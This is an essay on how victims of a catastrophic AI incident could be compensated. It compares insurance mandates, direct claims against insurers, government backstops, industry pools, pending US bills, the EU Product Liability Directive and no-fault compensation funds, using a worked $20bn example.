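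Money could also come from other AI companies. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that they pay whatever a liable developer cannot, each in proportion to the risk it poses. A formula might estimate that risk from a firm's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay a failed competitor's claims. He wants the companies to watch one another, since each would be paying for the others' disasters.

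| Proposal | Who pays | Direct claim for victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Insurers, up to a cap | None proposed |
| Trout, 2025 | A specialised insurer or mutual | Depends on the policy terms that the law requires |
| Stetler | Insurers, an industry pool and federal reinsurance | Depends on the policy terms and the statute |
| CSIS | Insurers, then the industry, then the government | None proposed |
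| AI Frontiers | Bond investors | None proposed |
| Friedman | Other AI developers, once a court finds one liable | None proposed |

A legislature could add a direct claim to any of these schemes, and it has a good opportunity to do so when public money is involved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a government that promises in advance to cover extreme losses can ask for something in return. The government could require insurers to accept direct claims.

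### Bills in Congress and the states

The most detailed federal bill on catastrophic AI risk would not help victims collect compensation. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require safety plans, audits and incident reports, and would let the government suspend a dangerous model (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would not require insurance, set up a compensation fund or let anyone sue an insurer.

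The bill would even limit one possible source of compensation. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety, but victims could not sue that organisation for negligently approving a model that then caused a catastrophe. They could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

States could still let victims sue any liability insurer directly, as Wisconsin does, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. The bill does stop states from imposing new duties on developers about the disclosure, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks. A state could probably also make AI developers buy insurance, but requiring them to pass an insurer's safety audit first might conflict with the bill.

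Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems and a public registry connected with foreign providers.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, summarises a model bill for state legislatures that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims could sue without proving a defect, and developers could not force them into arbitration. Every developer that had contributed to the AI model would be liable for the whole loss, which would give victims some protection if one of them became insolvent. The summary does not mention compulsory insurance or claims against insurers.

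An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This would also defeat a direct claim against the insurer, because an insurer owes nothing if its policyholder is not liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law also makes them liable.

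OpenAI backed the Illinois bill in April 2026. Its federal blueprint, published that June, accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined and states the principle without turning it into a workable standard.

### A $20bn catastrophe

Suppose an attacker uses a developer's model to shut down hospitals and power stations. Victims prove losses of $20bn, and a court holds the developer liable. The developer has $300m of private insurance, with a $5bn government backstop above it. The developer is bankrupt, and secured lenders take its remaining assets.

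The policy required the developer to test every new version of the model before release. The developer skipped a test, so the insurer is entitled to refuse payment. The backstop, like the American terrorism insurance programme, covers part of a loss only when an insurer has to pay it, so it owes nothing either.

| What the law gives victims | Money available | Payment per dollar of loss | Victim with a $400,000 loss |
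|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own rights under the policy | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| A claim on the insurer, free of policy defences | $300m | 1.5 cents | $6,000 |
| A claim free of policy defences that also reaches the backstop | $5.3bn | 26.5 cents | $106,000 |

The middle row shows what victims receive if the developer's breach still frees the backstop from paying, even though the insurer has to pay. A legislature could easily produce this result by accident if it barred policy defences in one statute and created the backstop in another. The backstop provides 25 of the 26.5 cents, so its terms matter far more to these victims than the insurer's.

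The statute could let victims collect from the $5bn through an administrator, without suing the government. It could require the backstop to pay whenever victims' proven losses exceed the private cover, whether or not the policy was valid. The statute would still need to give victims a right to challenge a refusal in court, because a government can usually be sued for money only where a statute allows it.

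### What victims would gain

The argument for a direct claim starts from the likelihood that a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Friedman cites estimates of $125bn for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16tn for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the US, and doubts that any AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where any damages award would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

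The richest developers might be able to survive a $20bn claim, so their victims would not need to sue the insurer. Letting them do so would cost the insurer almost nothing extra, however, because it would have to pay its solvent policyholder anyway. A wealthy parent company might also keep its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and the subsidiary's victims would then need the insurance.

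Victims also cannot make a developer comply with its insurance policy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's comments on Californian policy, contracts cannot allocate risk efficiently when they harm outsiders, because the outsiders are not parties to them. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because supporters of AI insurance want insurers to set safety conditions. One specialist insurer, AIUC, already makes its cover conditional on a safety certificate that depends on quarterly tests, according to CSIS. Each added condition gives a developer another way to lose its cover, which would leave people it has never dealt with to bear the loss.

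Insurers can answer that developers follow a policy's conditions because they fear losing cover. If victims are paid regardless, the insurer loses some of that power. But it can still cancel the policy before a disaster, charge more, or recover the money from a developer that survives. Barring policy defences also gives the insurer a stronger reason to check that the developer ran the required tests, because it can no longer use a missed test to avoid paying. Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly on the ground that insurers will monitor developers closely.

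Delay also harms victims. Someone who has lost a parent or needs surgery may not be able to wait while one court decides whether the developer is liable and another decides whether the policy is valid. A single action against the insurer should be quicker, but it would still be slow because the court would have to investigate a complicated technical failure. Emergency payments, like those the nuclear insurers made at Three Mile Island, would help victims more in the first few months than any right to sue.

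### What insurers and taxpayers would object to

If insurers could not use policy defences against victims, they might raise premiums or refuse to sell cover. On a rough calculation, barring those defences need not be expensive. If they would otherwise defeat one valid claim in ten, the insurer would pay all of every 100 valid claims instead of 90, which raises its expected payments by about 11 per cent. The figure for AI could be higher, because the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe are probably also the most likely to ignore the safety conditions in their policies.

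Insurers are already withdrawing from AI cover without any such law. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests for such exclusions. These insurers still had their policy defences, as American pollution insurers did when they withdrew in the mid-1980s, so losing those defences can't be their main worry. CSIS also cites two insurance scholars, Abraham and Sharkey, who expect a separate market for AI cover to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Even if they are right, compulsory cover could leave a few insurers deciding which developers may operate. A mutual would reduce that danger, and new companies might guarantee the developers' liabilities, as they did for oil tankers in 1994.

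Victims with a direct claim would also still have to prove liability and causation. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a biological weapon and combines its answers with published research, the insurer can argue that the model made no real difference, or that the developer took reasonable care. Victims may not even know which company's model the terrorist used. Strict liability would remove the argument about reasonable care, but not the one about causation. These problems are a good reason to reform liability law alongside introducing direct claims, but they do not justify letting a valid claim fail because the developer missed a deadline in its policy.

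A more serious objection to a claim against the insurer alone is that victims might recover very little. After a $20bn catastrophe, the insurer's $300m would pay them 1.5 cents in the dollar, which would hardly justify years of litigation. If the losses were $600m, the same $300m would cover half of them, and the insurer and backstop together would cover them in full. A direct claim on private insurance is therefore most useful when an accident is large enough to bankrupt a start-up but the losses do not far exceed its insurance.

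Taxpayers have the best objection to a claim that reaches the backstop. In the example, the developer saved money by skipping a test, and the public pays $5bn. Other developers may take more risks if they expect the same treatment. According to CSIS, an industry report criticises the terrorism programme as a subsidy in practice.

Refusing to pay the victims would do little to discourage the developer, though, because it is bankrupt and its shareholders have lost their investment. It would be better to charge developers a fee for the backstop in advance, suspend those that break safety rules, and let the government claim against a failed developer's remaining assets. If the government refuses to pay, it will still bear part of the cost through hospitals and welfare payments, and it may face irresistible pressure to compensate victims anyway.

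Another option is to make the AI industry pay before the public does. Friedman argues that companies will watch their competitors more closely if they expect those competitors to take more risks under such a scheme. But one catastrophe could hurt every AI company at once. AI Frontiers warns that an event severe enough to trigger its bonds would probably cause AI share prices to fall sharply. Developers that rely on investors' money might then be unable to pay their share. The scheme should therefore collect some of the money beforehand, or require security for it, and use public money only after the industry's contribution runs out.

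*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour, with private insurance for ordinary harms and a public or pooled layer for shared failures. It warns that promises of indemnity can fail just when many users need compensation at once. Political support is harder to find. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a government backstop has poor prospects in the near term, because no large AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the toughest state bills up to June 2026 gained little support, while modest ones became law.

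### Designing the claim

A legislature would have to decide when victims can sue the insurer. The simplest rule would let them sue immediately after a catastrophe, whether or not the developer is solvent, as the tanker convention does. If that is too broad, the law should at least let them sue when the developer enters bankruptcy in any country, is dissolved, or fails to answer a claim within a fixed time, such as 90 days. The British list of insolvency events would be too narrow because it would exclude most developers that file for Chapter 11.

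The backstop needs its own trigger for payment. CSIS recommends defining in advance which kinds of model failure qualify, how large the total losses must be and which official certifies the event. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. The dispute involved about $1.4bn and was settled only in January 2024. The official should also have a deadline, and victims should be able to appeal the decision. Otherwise victims could wait years for a decision or lose the money because the official refused to certify the event.

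Small differences in the definition of a catastrophe could exclude whole groups of victims. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of property damage, from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute model bill requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, but it can count harm over 12 months. An explosion that killed 60 people would meet the first test but might fail the second. If a chatbot contributed to 120 separate suicides in a year, they would meet only the second test. A backstop for AI should probably count repeated harms from the same model, because software can injure very large numbers of people one at a time.

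The law should bar defences that depend on the developer's conduct towards its insurer: misleading answers, late notice, unpaid premiums, missed safety tests and refusal to cooperate. It should also bar clauses under which the insurer pays only after the developer has paid the victims or its own retention. The insurer should still be able to contest the developer's liability. The law must also specify the harms that compulsory insurance must cover, including bodily injury, so that insurers cannot exclude them.

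Deliberate wrongdoing is harder, because insurers would probably demand the tanker convention's exception for wilful misconduct, which would free them from paying if a developer knowingly released a dangerous model. The law could allow this defence to the insurer but not to the backstop. In the $20bn example, victims would then receive 25 cents in the dollar instead of 26.5. Accepting that reduction to keep the insurer in the market seems reasonable.

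A cap would let insurers work out the most they could lose. The law should specify whether the cap applies to each event, each model or each year, and defence costs should not count towards it. The law could cap the insurer's liability without capping the developer's. Suppose a developer with $30bn of available assets causes the $20bn catastrophe. If the law limited its liability to the $5.3bn of insurance and backstop, victims would lose $14.7bn that the developer could have paid. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but this supports limiting the compulsory cover more than it supports protecting a developer's own wealth.

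Since $5.3bn is not enough to pay everyone in full, the scheme should pay pro rata, with early part-payments and a reserve for later illness. It might also put injured people ahead of businesses. If $4bn of the $20bn in losses were for death and injury, those victims would be paid in full, leaving $1.3bn for the other $16bn, or about 8 cents in the dollar. Businesses can object that this would ruin some of them, but they can more easily insure against property damage and interruption, whereas nobody can fully insure against losing a parent. Insurers that had already paid those businesses should be paid last.

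Victims also need to know whom to sue. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large frontier developers, which would have to register before operating. Congress could add each developer's insurer, policy limit and policy expiry date to that list, and require the insurer to notify the government before it cancels. Tankers already carry certificates naming their insurers. Victims need to know the policy limit to judge whether a claim is worth pursuing, although developers might object that publishing it encourages people to sue for that amount. Businesses that use AI would also have to record which model they used, because victims need to identify the developer before they can look up its insurer.

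Foreign developers could avoid all this unless the law made insurance a condition of doing business. A country could require each one to name a local guarantor that accepts claims in its courts. The guarantor should also have assets there, as Spain's experience after the *Prestige* spill shows. This rule would still not reach a foreign developer that published its model for anyone to download and sold nothing in the country. The Future of Life Institute bill would make such a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, but victims could have trouble collecting the money.

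### A fund that needs no lawsuit

A compensation fund could pay people in those cases without anyone suing the developer. Victims would show that a recognised AI catastrophe had injured them, and the fund would assess their losses. They would not have to prove negligence, find the insurer or wait for a bankruptcy court.

Article 8(5) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets member states use existing national compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims who cannot obtain compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because no company is liable under the Directive. Under the article, these schemes should preferably not be funded from public revenues. Member states do not have to provide a scheme, so victims in a country without one gain nothing from the article. The Directive itself does not give victims a direct claim against an insurer.

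The Directive's other rules make claims against a solvent company easier. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly treat software, including AI systems, as a product. They make companies liable for defects without proof of fault. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative. The law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective.

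The US has run a fund of this kind for vaccines since the 1980s. Manufacturers pay a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against, and people who believe a vaccine injured them generally have to apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Applicants do not have to prove anyone was careless.

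Such a list would be harder to write for AI. Doctors can study how often a vaccine causes a particular reaction, but an AI system might cause harms as different as a blackout, a poisoning or a financial loss. An AI fund would probably need experts to investigate each catastrophe once and decide whether AI had caused it. Victims would then only have to prove that the event had harmed them. Someone injured in a small incident that the experts never investigated would still have to sue.

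| Question | Direct claim on the insurer and backstop | Compensation fund |
|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove the developer liable? | Yes | No |
| What if nobody can identify the developer? | The claim usually fails | The fund can still pay |
| How much can each victim receive? | Full damages, if the money lasts | Whatever the fund's rules allow, which may be less |
| Who decides? | A court | An administrator, ideally with a right of appeal |

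A fund does not solve the shortage of money. Five developers would each have to pay $100m a year for ten years to build up $5bn, ignoring interest. That is ten times what AI Frontiers thought each might agree to pay annually for its bonds. If the catastrophe happened in the second year, the fund would have to borrow, and the government would probably have to guarantee the loan. Lower awards would make the money go further, but seriously injured people might then be worse off than under ordinary liability law.

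Developers might also become less careful if a fund replaced their liability and charged them all the same levy. The fund should therefore take over the victims' claims after paying them, as South Korea's government did after the *Hebei Spirit* spill, and pursue the developer and its insurer. The fund would still need a direct claim against the insurer that is free of policy defences. Otherwise, the insurer could rely on a developer's missed safety test to defeat the fund's claim, as it could have done against the victims, and keep the $300m while the fund's contributors paid.
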